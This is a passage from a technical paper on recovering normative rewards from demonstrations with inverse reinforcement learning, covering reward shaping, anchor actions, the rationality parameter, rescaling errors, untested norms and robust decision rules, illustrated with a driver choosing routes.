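where a₀ is any fixed action. This is a condition of Cao and colleagues with the known task reward subtracted. With 100 states and four actions there are 300 equations for 100 unknowns, so behaviour that comes from some other kind of norm will generally violate them. In the quiet zone, a charge of u for every step that begins inside would make both of the numbers that behaviour determines equal to γu. They are 9 and 0 for the driver with the entry norm, so no state-only norm explains this driver.

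The observer could respond with a richer state that records whether the car has just entered, is settled inside, has just left or is settled outside. The entry norm then becomes a charge of 9 on "just entered", which is a state-only norm. But a charge of 1 on "settled inside" and 10 on "just left" is also a state-only norm, and the sum given earlier shows that the two are equivalent at γ = 0.9. The condition on links also fails, because a car that has just entered or is settled inside can next be only "settled inside" or "just left", and no other states lead to those two. The four states therefore form two unlinked groups.

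So the assumption removes shaping in this example only if the state omits how the car got there. The assumption suits norms about noise, danger or pollution, which depend on where a car is and how fast it is moving. It suits trespass less well, because the wrong may be crossing the boundary without permission, and it can't express a duty to signal before turning unless the state includes the signal.

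Some algorithms learn a reward term and a shaping term together, and the reward term is meant to capture the norm. Kang shows that in one of them, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, infinitely many divisions between the two terms fit equally well if the reward term can depend on actions. The algorithm still needs the assumption that the reward depends only on the state, along with conditions on the dynamics.

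### One action set to zero

Economists more often fix the reward of one action in each state, called the anchor action by Kang. In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst specifies its cost in advance. An observer of norms might assume that waiting, or carrying on as before, never incurs a normative penalty.

Write a_s for the anchor action in state s and set R_N(s, a_s) = 0. The total reward of the anchor is then the known R_T(s, a_s), and the soft value satisfies

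V(s) = R_T(s, a_s) − (1/β) log π(a_s|s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a_s].

Only V is unknown. Kang proves that an equation of this form has exactly one solution, because discounting shrinks the difference between any two candidates at every step. Once the observer has V, the formula for soft-optimal residuals gives R_N for the other actions. The method uses the known task reward directly and works in random environments and for norms that depend on actions.

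Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation, not a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That description is fair if the purpose is to predict behaviour in the same environment, but it can be badly wrong as a claim about someone's norms. For example, a driver's normative reward might be −1 for every step that begins inside the quiet zone, including the step on which the car leaves, and 0 for every other step, with γ = 0.9.

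| Description of the norm | Entering | Each step of staying | Leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true norm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving set to zero | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Staying set to zero | 9 | 0 | −9 |

All three rows produce the same behaviour. In the last row, the driver appears to put down a deposit of 9 on entry and get it back on leaving. Staying inside delays the refund, so the driver loses 0.9 for each further step, the same amount as in the other rows.

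The anchor equation gives the size of such errors. If the anchor action does incur charges, the inferred residual differs from the true one by a shaping term. The magnitude of that term's potential at each state is the total discounted charge for always taking the anchor action from there. In the example, a charge of 1 for staying adds up to 10 for a car that never leaves, and it reappears as 9 at the boundary. With γ = 0.99 it would reappear as 99, so a small charge that the observer wrongly assumed to be zero can produce a large fictitious one when the demonstrator is patient.

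Assuming no penalty for leaving is the milder choice here, and economists make the same assumption when they set the scrap value to zero. It lets the observer distinguish a driver who objects to entering from one who objects to each further step inside. For the driver in the table, it divides the penalty between entering and staying, which is close to the truth. But some norms concern leaving. For example, a driver should not leave the scene of an accident, and a household robot should close the cupboard doors before it leaves the kitchen. The assumption also covers only one boundary, and the observer needs a similar assumption for every other part of the environment that shaping could affect.

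### Deadlines and direct comparisons

An observer can use a fixed deadline to tell when a charge falls due. On the last step there is no future to consider, so a driver who enters the quiet zone then pays 9 under the entry norm and nothing under the stay-and-leave norm. Cao and colleagues, extending a result of Kim and colleagues, prove that a fixed horizon can determine the reward up to a constant. In a deterministic environment where the demonstrator can wait at the starting point and reach every state within d moves, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough. The observer must know any final reward and see the driver's choices at each remaining time, which takes many trips. The norm also has to stay the same as the deadline approaches. Most importantly, no charges can fall after the deadline, because a driver who parks in the zone overnight and expects to pay for leaving in the morning still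 has a future to consider.

The observer could also ask people to compare pieces of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues study judges who usually prefer the piece with more reward and whose errors follow the Boltzmann pattern. Comparisons between whole trips leave open any shaping that has the same potential at every starting point. Comparisons between fragments of any length remove shaping altogether. For example, a judge could compare the single step on which a car enters the zone with a single step inside it. After the observer subtracts the task rewards, the entering step is worse under the entry norm, and the step inside is worse under the stay-and-leave norm. This result requires unlimited comparisons, errors that follow the Boltzmann pattern exactly, and a judge who evaluates each fragment alone. Someone who sees a car cross into a quiet zone is likely to think of the noise it is about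 to make, and the comparison then again mixes the penalty for entering with the penalties that follow.

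## Does the known task reward fix the strength of the norm?

A soft-optimal driver's choices determine the norm up to shaping only if the observer knows β, which is rare. Without β, the choices do not determine the scale of the total reward. This is harmless when the aim is to learn the whole reward, but it distorts the residual left after subtracting the known task reward.

### Rescaling the total reward

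An exactly optimal demonstrator behaves the same if one multiplies every reward by a positive number c. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars, and they regard the ambiguity as superficial because the two versions produce the same behaviour in every environment. The known task reward, however, comes in fixed units. If the observer's estimate of the total reward is c times the true one, subtracting R_T leaves

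cR − R_T = cR_N + (c − 1)R_T.

This is a rescaled norm plus a share of the old task reward. On the three routes, setting c = 2 changes the total rewards from (5, 7, 0) to (10, 14, 0), and subtracting the task rewards (10, 7, 0) leaves a residual of (0, 7, 0). The penalty on A has been replaced by a bonus for B. This mistake can be detected on new tasks but not from the observed behaviour.

| Task rewards of A, B, C | Total with the true norm | Choice | Total with (0, 7, 0) | Choice |
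|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 7, 0 (observed) | 5, 7, 0 | B | 10, 14, 0 | B |
| 13, 7, 0 | 8, 7, 0 | A | 13, 14, 0 | B |
| 0, 0, 5 | −5, 0, 5 | C | 0, 7, 5 | B |

In the last row, only C serves the new task and no norm opposes it. The robot still takes B, which was the right route for the old task.

To see why, suppose an engineer adds the mistaken residual to a new task reward R_T′. Dividing the sum by c doesn't change the robot's choices, and it gives

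R_N + (1/c)R_T′ + (1 − 1/c)R_T.

The norm now has its correct strength, but the robot pursues a mixture of the new task and the old one, with weights that add up to one. At c = 2, the two weights are equal. For c below 1, the old task has a negative weight, so the robot works against it. As c approaches zero, the residual approaches −R_T, the residual that cancels the task.

Rescaling rewards, a routine step in data processing, can cause this error. Amin and Singh rescale every non-constant reward so that the lowest state has 0 and the highest has 1. Applied to the routes, this scaling turns (5, 7, 0) into (0.71, 1, 0). If the observer then subtracts the task reward in its original units, the residual is about (−9.3, −6, 0), which is close to the negative of the task reward. When this residual is added to new task rewards of (0, 5, 1), the robot goes to C, although B has the highest task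 reward and the true norm does not penalise it.

### The role of the rationality parameter

A soft-optimal driver's choices depend on the product βR. If the true value is β and the observer assumes β̂, the observer infers a total reward of (β/β̂)R, so β/β̂ takes the place of c. For the driver with β = 1, the log-odds of B over A (the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities) are 2. The inferred charge on A, relative to B, is

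2/β̂ + 3,

where 3 is the task reward that the driver gives up by taking B. The table sets the residual of B to zero and shows what the same trips imply under different assumptions.

| Assumed β | Implied c | Residual of A | Residual of B | Residual of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | −7 | 0 | −7 |
| 1 (true) | 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −4 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Very large | Near 0 | Near −3 | 0 | Near 7 |

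As the assumed β grows, the inferred charge on A approaches 3, the value for an exactly optimal driver who uses both routes. As the assumed β falls towards zero, the charge grows without limit. The error also affects C, about which the driver has no norm. An observer who assumes a β of 0.5 reports a charge on C as large as the one on A, although the driver avoids C only because it is slow.

This problem is easy to miss from work on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a wrong β only rescales the learned reward for both soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational demonstrators, so the reward still ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the observer learned it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) contrasts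 β with the discount factor, where any error can matter. An observer who wants to recover the residual needs the correct values of both β and the discount factor.

Many researchers set β to 1. Kang does so by convention, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that the usual model of pairwise comparisons does too. When the whole reward is unknown, this only chooses a unit. But a known R_T already has a unit, and the value of β depends on it. If R_T counts minutes, β = 1 means that an advantage of one minute multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The same driver has β = 1/60 if R_T counts seconds. An observer who switched to seconds and kept β at 1 would infer a charge of 182 seconds, barely above the minimum of 180, when the true charge is 300.

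Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, derives soft-optimal choice from axioms about consistent preferences and finds that none of them determines β. Pitis adds that claims about the right value of β are meaningless until the scale of the reward is fixed. Here R_T fixes the scale, so β has a true value, but the observer still has to find it.

One conceivable source is the size of the driver's mistakes. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that β corresponds one-to-one to the average amount by which a chooser falls short of the best option. For the driver with β = 1, the shortfall is about 0.24 minutes per trip. But this is measured in total reward, which includes the norm, so the observer would need to know the norm's strength already to measure the shortfall directly.

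### Two tasks in one environment

The *Survey* reports that estimating β requires a calibration reward, a known reward against which to check a person's choices. The task reward isn't enough by itself because the driver is also pursuing something else, but a known change in the task reward can be used for calibration if the norm and β stay the same.

Let π₁ and π₂ be the driver's policies under task rewards R_T1 and R_T2, with soft values V₁ and V₂. The formula for soft-optimal residuals gives R_N once from each task. Subtracting one version from the other removes R_N and leaves

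(1/β)[log π₁(a|s) − log π₂(a|s)] = R_T1(s, a) − R_T2(s, a) − D(s) + γE[D(s′)],

where D = V₁ − V₂. The change in log-probabilities, divided by β, therefore equals the change in task reward up to shaping. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 equations, one for each state-action pair, and only 101 unknowns, namely β and the values of D.

Two different values of β can both satisfy these equations only if the change in log-probabilities is a shaping term. The change in task reward is then also a shaping term. Since shaping doesn't affect a soft-optimal policy, the driver would behave identically in both tasks. Any change in the task reward that isn't a shaping term identifies β.

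In the route example, suppose the second task has rewards (13, 7, 0), perhaps because roadworks have made the alternatives to A slower. The total rewards become (8, 7, 0), and A's share of trips rises from 11.9% to 73.1%. The log-odds of B over A fall by 3, from 2 to −1, when A's task reward rises by 3, so β = 1 and the charge on A is 2/1 + 3 = 5. An observer who had assumed β = 0.5 and inferred the residual (0, 7, 0) would have predicted a rise to only 38%.

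If t is the task advantage of A over B and n is the charge on A, the log-odds are β(n − t). They are zero when t = n, so the charge equals the task advantage at which the driver uses the two routes equally often. An observer who could find that point would not need β, but an observer with only two tasks needs it to calculate where the point lies between 3 and 6.

The calculation doesn't need much data if the driver uses both routes regularly. With 100 trips under each task, the standard error is about 0.13 for β and 0.18 for the charge. A smaller change in the task reward would make β less certain, because sampling error in the log-odds would be larger relative to the change.

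Some changes to the task reward give the observer no information about β because they don't affect behaviour. Adding 3 to every route's reward gives (13, 10, 3) and leaves the shares unchanged. In the quiet zone with γ = 0.9, an employer could pay the driver 9 for entering, deduct 1 for each step of staying and deduct 10 for leaving. These payments form a shaping term, so the driver would behave as before.

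Changing the environment while keeping the task doesn't fix the strength of the norm either. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare experts who share one reward but face different dynamics or discount factors. Like Cao and colleagues, they subtract one expert's formula from the other's to recover the reward up to a constant, and they take β as given. If β is unknown, a reward of cR with β/c predicts the same behaviour as R with β in every environment. The residual cR_N + (c − 1)R_T therefore fits the experts' behaviour as well as R_N does, however many environments are compared. Only a known change in the task reward sets the scale, because the change in behaviour can be measured against it.

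The two-task method assumes that β is the same in both tasks, which may not be true of a person who is tired or in a hurry during one of them. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) replaces the standard fixed β with one that varies with the expected reliability of each judgement. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) fits β to simulated biased choosers and examines how much the fitted value varies across reward functions. If the driver's β were twice as high in the second task, the same log-odds of 2 and −1 would imply a charge of 5.4 instead of 5. But whatever the two values of β, the charge must lie between 3 and 6, because the driver prefers B in the first task and A in the second. A third task would provide a check on whether β is constant, because if it is, the log-odds must fall in a straight line as A's task advantage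 increases.

The inferred charge also depends on how the observer counts the options, because soft-optimal choice treats every option as a separate alternative. In Pitis's example, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases of one another, and gives those ten a combined 91% of the probability. Suppose the observer records two nearly identical lanes of B as separate routes, each with 44% of trips, while the driver thinks of them as one. The log-odds of either lane over A are then only 1.3, and with β = 1 the inferred charge falls to 4.3. A second task would not reveal the mistake, because the log-odds still change by 3.

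### Where the norm is silent

An observer with only one task can still find β if the norm is known to be silent somewhere that the task reward varies. Suppose the norm concerns only A and imposes a charge of w. The choice between B and C then depends on the task alone, while the choice between B and A involves both task and norm:

log-odds of B over C = 7β = 7,

log-odds of B over A = βw − 3β = 2.

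The first equation gives β = 1 and the second gives w = 5. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) states the general condition for choices between pairs of options whose rewards are weighted sums. If the differences between options vary in enough independent directions, the choices identify each weight multiplied by the sharpness of choice. They don't identify the weights and the sharpness separately, so the paper requires the weights to add up to one. For a residual reward, fixing the task's weight at 1 also separates the two.

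If the norm is silent on B and C, the scale ambiguity also disappears for an exactly optimal driver. The mistaken residual cR_N + (c − 1)R_T gives B 7(c − 1) more than C, and this difference is zero only if c = 1. But the driver's choice of B still shows only that the penalty on A is at least 3.

In practice, the two silent options must be close enough in value for the driver to use both. The driver with β = 1 takes C on about one trip in 1,250, so an observer of 100 trips would probably never see it. Two ordinary streets that differ by a minute would give a better estimate of β.

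The anchor method sets the norm to zero for one action in each state, which fixes the shaping term but not the scale of randomness, β. Kang's proof gives exactly one reward for a given β, so an observer who doesn't know β gets a different residual for every assumed value. If the norm is also zero for a second action in just one state, this generally supplies the equation needed to determine β.

The assumption of silence can fail without showing in the data. If the driver again values the view along B at 2 minutes, the total rewards are (5, 9, 0), and the log-odds are 9 for B over C and 4 for B over A. An observer who believed that only A had a residual would infer β = 9/7 and a charge of about 6.1, mistaking the driver's liking for the view partly for decisiveness and partly for disapproval of A.

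### Weight and content

The total reward can be written as R_T + wR_N to distinguish what a norm requires from how much someone cares about it. Here R_N specifies the seriousness of each violation, and w is the weight the driver gives to the norm. Behaviour depends on w and R_N only through their product. A penalty of 5 could reflect a violation of seriousness 5 with a weight of 1, or one of seriousness 10 with a weight of 0.5. Observing more tasks cannot distinguish these descriptions, even if the observer knows β.

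This ambiguity is much less troublesome than the scale of the total reward. It doesn't mix the old task into the norm, and a robot needs only the product to behave like the driver. It matters when someone wants to say whether a driver has strict standards or strong convictions. That requires a measure of seriousness from outside the behaviour, such as a schedule of fines. (If one writes the norm as a constraint, w becomes a Lagrange multiplier.)

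The relative seriousness of offences is easier to learn than the strength of the norm. If one driver's charges are 5 for using a residential street and 2 for using a bus lane, and another's are 10 and 4, the two may share a norm, with the second driver giving it twice the weight. A third driver with charges of 5 and 4 must have a different view of the offences' relative seriousness, whatever weight that driver gives the norm.

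Subtracting the task reward can also give the wrong norm when weights vary by context. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, an active norm with weight w leaves a weight of only 1 − w for the task, so the total reward is (1 − w)R_T + wR_N. Subtracting the full R_T leaves w(R_N − R_T) instead of wR_N. The inferred norm then includes a penalty on task reward, even if the observer knows β exactly. The observer must therefore know the task's weight in that context as well as the formula for R_T.

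### Norms that override the task

The choices of an exactly optimal driver only bound the charge. A driver who takes B under task rewards of (10, 7, 0) and A under (13, 7, 0) must have a charge between 3 and 6. The second choice also rules out any c above 1.5, including the residual (0, 7, 0). Intermediate tasks could narrow the interval, as in a binary search, but only because this driver takes A once its task reward is high enough.

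Some norms are meant to be absolute. A driver may refuse to go through a crowd of pedestrians however much time it would save. Each refusal gives only a lower bound on the penalty for breaking the norm. If the driver refuses to save 1,000 minutes, the penalty is equivalent to at least 1,000 minutes. No finite series of refusals can therefore distinguish an absolute prohibition from a finite penalty larger than any time saving the driver has been offered.

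A large enough finite penalty may have the same practical effect as an absolute prohibition when task rewards are bounded. If task rewards lie between 0 and 10 per step and γ = 0.9, a policy's total discounted task reward can't exceed 100. An immediate penalty of more than 100 then deters any action that is certain to violate the norm.

Penalties of different sizes can again lead to different behaviour when a violation is only a risk. Suppose a route saves 3 minutes but carries a 0.1% chance of a violation. With a penalty of 1,000 minutes, the expected penalty is 1 minute and the driver takes the route. With a penalty of a million minutes, the expected penalty is 1,000 minutes and the driver avoids it. A driver who takes the route therefore has a penalty of at most 3,000 minutes, so behaviour can rule out an infinite penalty, though it can't confirm one.

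Pitis's axioms exclude infinite penalties because they include the continuity condition of standard expected-utility theory, under which a small enough risk of even the worst outcome is worth taking for a better prospect. A norm that forbids any added risk of a violation breaks this condition, so no finite reward function can represent it. But the driver who accepts a 0.1% risk may still hold an absolute norm. If the norm forbids knowingly driving into a crowd, taking a route with a slight risk of an accident doesn't violate it, so the driver's willingness to take that route doesn't imply a finite penalty for violating the norm.

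Even under soft optimality, the observer can calculate only a lower bound on the penalty if the driver never takes A. The formula of Cao and colleagues requires every action to have a positive probability, because the logarithm of zero is not finite. A larger penalty always fits data with no trips on A at least slightly better, so there is no best finite estimate. With β = 1, zero such trips in 1,000 imply a penalty of at least about 8.8 at 95% confidence, if the driver takes B on almost all of the 1,000. With 10,000 trips, the bound rises to only about 11.1.

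An algorithm that has to return a number for the penalty must get it from some other assumption. Amin and Singh, for example, set a minimum and maximum reward when they define the feasible set, and the minimum limits how severe a penalty can be. If an engineer instead used the bound of 11.1 as the penalty, the robot would break the norm whenever doing so saved 12 minutes.

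## What can be learned about norms that the demonstrations never tested?

A driver who never takes route A gives up three minutes of task reward on every trip, so an observer can infer that the route carries a penalty. But most of the things a driver never does would have saved no time, so the observer learns much less from their absence.

Suppose a fourth route, D, runs through a harbour district and has a task reward of 2. The driver still takes B, whose task reward is 7. Behaviour reveals only differences in reward between routes, so we set B's residual to zero from here on.

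### Avoidance as evidence

An exactly optimal driver takes B only if D's total reward is no higher. So 2 + R_N(D) ≤ 7, and the residual of D is at most 5. The driver may like the harbour, have no view about it, or refuse to go there under any circumstances. A would have served the task better than B, so its residual must be a penalty, of at least 3.

Avoiding D is evidence for a ban on D only if a driver is more likely to avoid D with the ban than without it. An exactly optimal driver with no norm about D avoids it anyway. So if an observer starts out 10% confident that D is banned, and the only alternative is that no norm concerns D, the observer should still be 10% confident after seeing ten thousand trips along B.

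A soft-optimal driver with β = 1 and no norm about D would take D on about one trip in 170. A hundred trips without D are therefore 1.8 times as likely under a ban on D as under no norm, which raises the observer's probability of a ban from 10% to 17%. A thousand such trips raise it to 98%. By contrast, a driver with no norms would take A on 95% of trips, so a single trip that avoids A is 21 times as likely under a ban on A as under no norms.

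These inferences assume that the driver knew about the routes. A driver who has never heard of A won't take it, even if they don't disapprove of it. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about the available choices can be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

### Why a norm may go untested

Demonstrations may not cover some states because the demonstrator can't reach them. For example, a driver who never leaves an island without a railway can't show how to behave at a level crossing. Any value of the residual reward at level crossings fits the demonstrations equally well, but the value starts to matter when a task takes the car to the mainland.

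The driver could reach the harbour district but stays away from it, so the observer learns only that no path through the district has a total reward above 7. A single delivery there would be enough to make norms about the harbour matter, even if the roads stayed the same.

A norm can also go untested on a road that the driver uses every day. Suppose the driver objects to stopping in a bus bay on route B. Stopping there would only waste time, so an exactly optimal driver without the objection would also pass the bay. Amin and Singh list this case, where the same behaviour is optimal under two different rewards, separately from the ambiguities of constant rewards and rescaling. The objection can affect what the driver does once there is a reason to stop, such as a parcel for the shop beside the bay.

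Finally, some rewards add the same total whatever anyone does. One example is a constant reward, and another is a dislike of litter, if driving neither adds nor removes it. Amin and colleagues point out that no task reward in an environment can reveal a change to the norm that has the same total under every policy there. If actions have no effect at all in an environment, nothing about the norm can be learned there.

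Such rewards are a form of potential shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that a reward gives every action zero advantage under every policy if and only if it is a shaping term. For litter, a state's potential is minus the expected discounted total litter reward from that state onwards. For a constant reward of 1 with γ = 0.9, the potential is −10 everywhere, and the shaping term is 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1.

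The litter norm affects the robot's behavior once a task gives it a broom. Amin and colleagues prove that when norms depend only on the state, tasks can expose every difference between them except a constant. Given two norms that differ by more than a constant, they choose a task reward that exactly cancels one of them. They then give the agent a choice between two states whose total rewards differ under the other norm. An agent with the cancelled norm is indifferent between the states, while an agent with the other norm prefers one of them.

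Even adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless only if tasks never end, as they assume, or always last the same number of steps. If a trip ends on arrival and no reward follows, a robot that receives −1 per step has a reason to hurry, while one that receives +1 has a reason to delay arriving.

### What a soft-optimal driver can reveal

*Fast Rates* also determines how much a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals when β is known. The result covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards. Let h be the difference between two candidate residuals. The theorem has two parts:

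- The candidates produce the same distribution of trips exactly when h is a shaping term plus a change on events of probability zero.
- The candidates produce the same action probabilities in every state exactly when h is a shaping term.

The proof compares the two policies, π₁ and π₂, through their logarithms. If W is the difference between the two soft values, then

(1/β)[log π₂(a|s) − log π₁(a|s)] = h(s, a) + E[W(s′)] − W(s).

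There is no discount factor because the number of steps is fixed. If the trips have the same distribution, the left side is zero wherever the driver can go, and h equals the shaping term W(s) − E[W(s′)] there. Everywhere else, h is unrestricted.

A soft-optimal driver takes each action with positive probability. With finitely many states and actions, an event therefore has probability zero only if no sequence of actions from the starting point could bring it about. These events are the same for every bounded reward, so an observer can list them from the map before watching any trips. The list includes the level crossings on the mainland but not the harbour or the bus bay, since this driver occasionally takes D and occasionally stops in the bay. With unlimited trips, the observed frequencies determine both residuals up to shaping.

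When actions are continuous, the demonstrations also can't test events that have probability zero. If speed varies continuously, a soft-optimal driver has zero probability of driving at exactly 50 km/h, so a residual could contain a huge bonus for that exact speed without changing the driver's trips. A robot that maximised this residual exactly would always drive at 50 km/h. An engineer can avoid this by assuming that the residual varies smoothly with speed, but the trips can't confirm that assumption about norms.

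The requirement that rewards be bounded also matters, because an absolute norm can hide others. For example, a driver who refuses ever to enter the harbour never shows how to behave inside it.

The theorem is useful when a residual is built from a few features with unknown weights. Suppose a norm penalises noise and exhaust fumes, and every vehicle on the island produces equal units of both. Trips can then reveal the sum of the two weights but not each weight. *Fast Rates* proves that the combinations of weights that have no effect on the trips are the same whatever the true weights are, so the observer can find them in advance from the features and the dynamics. In this example, they show that an electric car, which is quiet and has no exhaust, would need a separate estimate of each weight only if some other vehicle on its roads produced noise without fumes or fumes without noise.

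### Seeing trips instead of policies

Both parts of the theorem describe the same driver, but they differ in what the observer sees. A full policy includes what the driver would do in states the driver never visits. Amin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to observe choices in states the driver can't reach, so they let the observer see only the occupancy.

For an exactly optimal driver, the full policy can reveal much more than the occupancy. Suppose the road through the harbour forks, and the quay route gives D a task reward of 2 while the market route gives 1. If the observer knew that the driver would take the market route, they could infer that the quay route's residual reward is at least 1 lower than the market route's. But the driver never reaches the fork, so the occupancy doesn't show which way it would turn. The freedom to lower the reward of an untaken action, which Schlaginhaufen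 and Kamgarpour describe, therefore applies to both turnings.

Recovering a policy from occupancy means dividing the share of time spent on each state-action pair by the share spent in the state. The demonstrations never reach the fork, so there this means dividing zero by zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give all actions equal probability in this case, and they say that the choice is arbitrary. An observer who forgot that it was arbitrary and applied the soft-optimal formula would conclude that the driver likes the two ways equally. Because the quay's task reward is higher by 1, the formula would produce a normative penalty of 1 on the quay without any data to support it.

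Finite data create the same difficulty for soft-optimal drivers. If β = 1 and no norm concerns D, there is a 55% chance that none of 100 trips use D, in which case the formula gives no finite residual for D. A common fix is to add one imaginary trip to each route's count. If 88 of the 100 trips used B and none used D, this gives D a residual of about +0.5, which comes from the imaginary trip rather than the driver's behavior.

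A confidence bound represents the evidence more accurately, as it does for a driver who never takes A. With β = 1 and B on 88% of trips, 100 trips without D show at 95% confidence that the residual of D is below about 1.6. A thousand such trips lower the bound to about −0.7, which is negative and so gives the first evidence of a penalty.

The amount of data needed also varies greatly between routes. If the other residuals are known and D's true residual is zero, estimating it with a standard error of 0.5 requires about 680 trips. The same precision for A requires 38 trips, because the driver takes A about twenty times as often. *Fast Rates* proves that the squared error in the feature weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trips, even if the driver visits some states rarely. But this result weights the error by how much each combination of feature weights affects behaviour,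 so a large error about the harbour adds little to the total because the driver seldom goes there.

A guarantee by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour has the same limitation. Suppose the total reward combines ten features, each between −1 and 1, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, about 19,000 sufficiently long demonstrations ensure at 95% confidence that the learned policy differs from the driver's by at most 0.45. This difference is measured on a scale from 0 to 2 and averaged over the states the driver visits. The learned policy could therefore be completely wrong in states that take up a fifth of the driver's time and still satisfy the bound. The guarantee doesn't restrict the learned policy in states the driver never visits.

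### Acting when the norm remains open

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. Skalse and Abate note that imitating the demonstrator doesn't require knowing their true preferences, but understanding them does. An engineer who wants a robot to repeat the driver's trips can ignore route D. But suppose floods close A and C, and a delivery near the harbour raises the task reward of D to 10, while B still has 7. The robot should then take D if D's residual is above −3. The exactly optimal driver's trips show only that this residual is at most 5, so they don't determine which route the robot should take.

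According to Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and act as if it were the true one. Here that could mean either route, with no indication of how costly a mistake would be. They propose to define a loss L(r, x) for each choice x and each feasible reward r, and to select the x that minimises

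max over feasible r of L(r, x).

In planning, the loss is the reward that the robot gives up by not following the best policy for r. The smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve measures how uninformative the data are for that purpose. Skalse and colleagues asked whether all feasible rewards are equivalent for the intended use. Lazzati and Metelli object that a negative answer doesn't establish how large the loss could be.

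Their method needs a limit on rewards, which they keep between 0 and 1. For route D, suppose no penalty exceeds 10, so the residual lies between −10 and 5. The following table compares their rule with four others.

| Rule | Choice | Loss if the residual of D is −10 | Loss if it is 0 | Loss if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no norm without evidence | D | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Assume the worst residual | B | 0 | 3 | 8 |
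| Minimise the worst loss | D on 53% of trips | 3.7 | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Average over a uniform prior | D | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first | Depends on the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that assumes there is no norm without evidence of one can do new things, and methods that look for the smallest set of constraints make the same assumption. But demonstrations often contain no evidence even for serious norms. Someone who demonstrates mopping has no reason to pour bleach into the fish tank, so the demonstration can't show that doing so is wrong.

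Assuming the worst residual protects against that mistake, but the result depends heavily on the limit placed on the residual. Without a limit, the robot must treat every action the demonstrator never took as possibly forbidden, so it can only imitate. If B closed and C reopened, the worst case would be unlimited for both C and D, and the rule couldn't choose between them.

Minimising the worst loss also accounts for what the robot gives up by being cautious. If the robot must commit to one route, it takes D, whose worst loss is 7, over B, whose worst loss is 8. If penalties could reach 20, the worst loss of D would be 17 and the robot would take B. Randomising lowers the worst expected loss, so the robot in the table takes D on 53% of trips. This is sensible when losses are just minutes, but a strange way to respect a possible prohibition, since a robot that breaks a rule on half its trips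 isn't complying with it.

Averaging requires a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible residual before seeing the data. Under a uniform prior from −10 to 5, the average residual is −2.5, so D is worth 7.5 and the robot takes it. An observer who assigns 90% probability to there being no norm and 10% to a penalty of 40 gets an average of −4 and chooses B. This disagreement can't be settled from an exactly optimal driver's trips, because they only rule out residuals above 5. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume the observer has no such prior.

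Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, uses demonstrations and comparisons to estimate how much better one policy is than another, which is a narrower problem than choosing a route. They show that the best estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences that the feasible rewards allow, and that its worst possible error is half the distance between them. In the new task, D's total minus B's lies between −7 and 8, so the best estimate is 0.5, with an error of up to 7.5. An estimate from an arbitrary feasible residual could be wrong by as much as 15.

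Their theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the algorithm's error exceeds this worst case by at most a chosen ε. The data and computation required grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. The theorem assumes that some reward satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. This is impossible if the observer requires a demonstrator to be exactly optimal, because no behavior can be better than optimal, so the observer has to allow for at least small mistakes.

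Lazzati and Metelli illustrate the algorithm with a simulated three-lane road on which Alice values three kinds of object differently. The algorithm used one demonstration and five comparisons to estimate how much she preferred always steering right to always steering left. The true difference was 0.39. The feasible rewards allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returned 0.20 with a possible error of 0.82, and the data didn't establish which policy Alice preferred. The example has only three unknown values and uses exact policies and dynamics, so it is more an illustration of the method than a test of it.

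When the worst case is too large, they recommend collecting more feedback. For route D, one question is enough. In the protocol of Amin and colleagues, the robot proposes a policy and a person objects only if it falls short of the best one by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of zero, the person objects to D exactly when its residual is below −3. Either response settles whether to use D for the delivery, although if the person doesn't object, the residual could still be anywhere from −3 to 5. The robot wouldn't need to ask about C if it reopened with its old task reward, because the driver's earlier choices already show that C's total is no higher than B's.

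Amin and colleagues also consider a version in which the person watches the robot act and corrects it. The person has to start the correction from the state where the robot went wrong, because a new trip by the person might never pass through that state. This produces demonstrations in the places the driver used to avoid. But the correction comes after the robot has made the mistake, so for norms about pedestrians the person needs to judge the plan before the robot sets off.

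## Does it help to treat the norm as a constraint?

No finite penalty can express a norm that outweighs every possible time saving, but a constraint can. In a constrained Markov decision process, the demonstrator maximises the task reward while keeping the expected total of a second quantity within a limit:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ R_T(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ε.

The cost function c gives each state-action pair a non-negative number, and ε is the budget. The constraint is hard if ε = 0, meaning the demonstrator may never do anything with a positive cost, and soft if ε > 0, which allows some violations. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, the observer knows R_T and tries to infer c.

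### What the known reward settles

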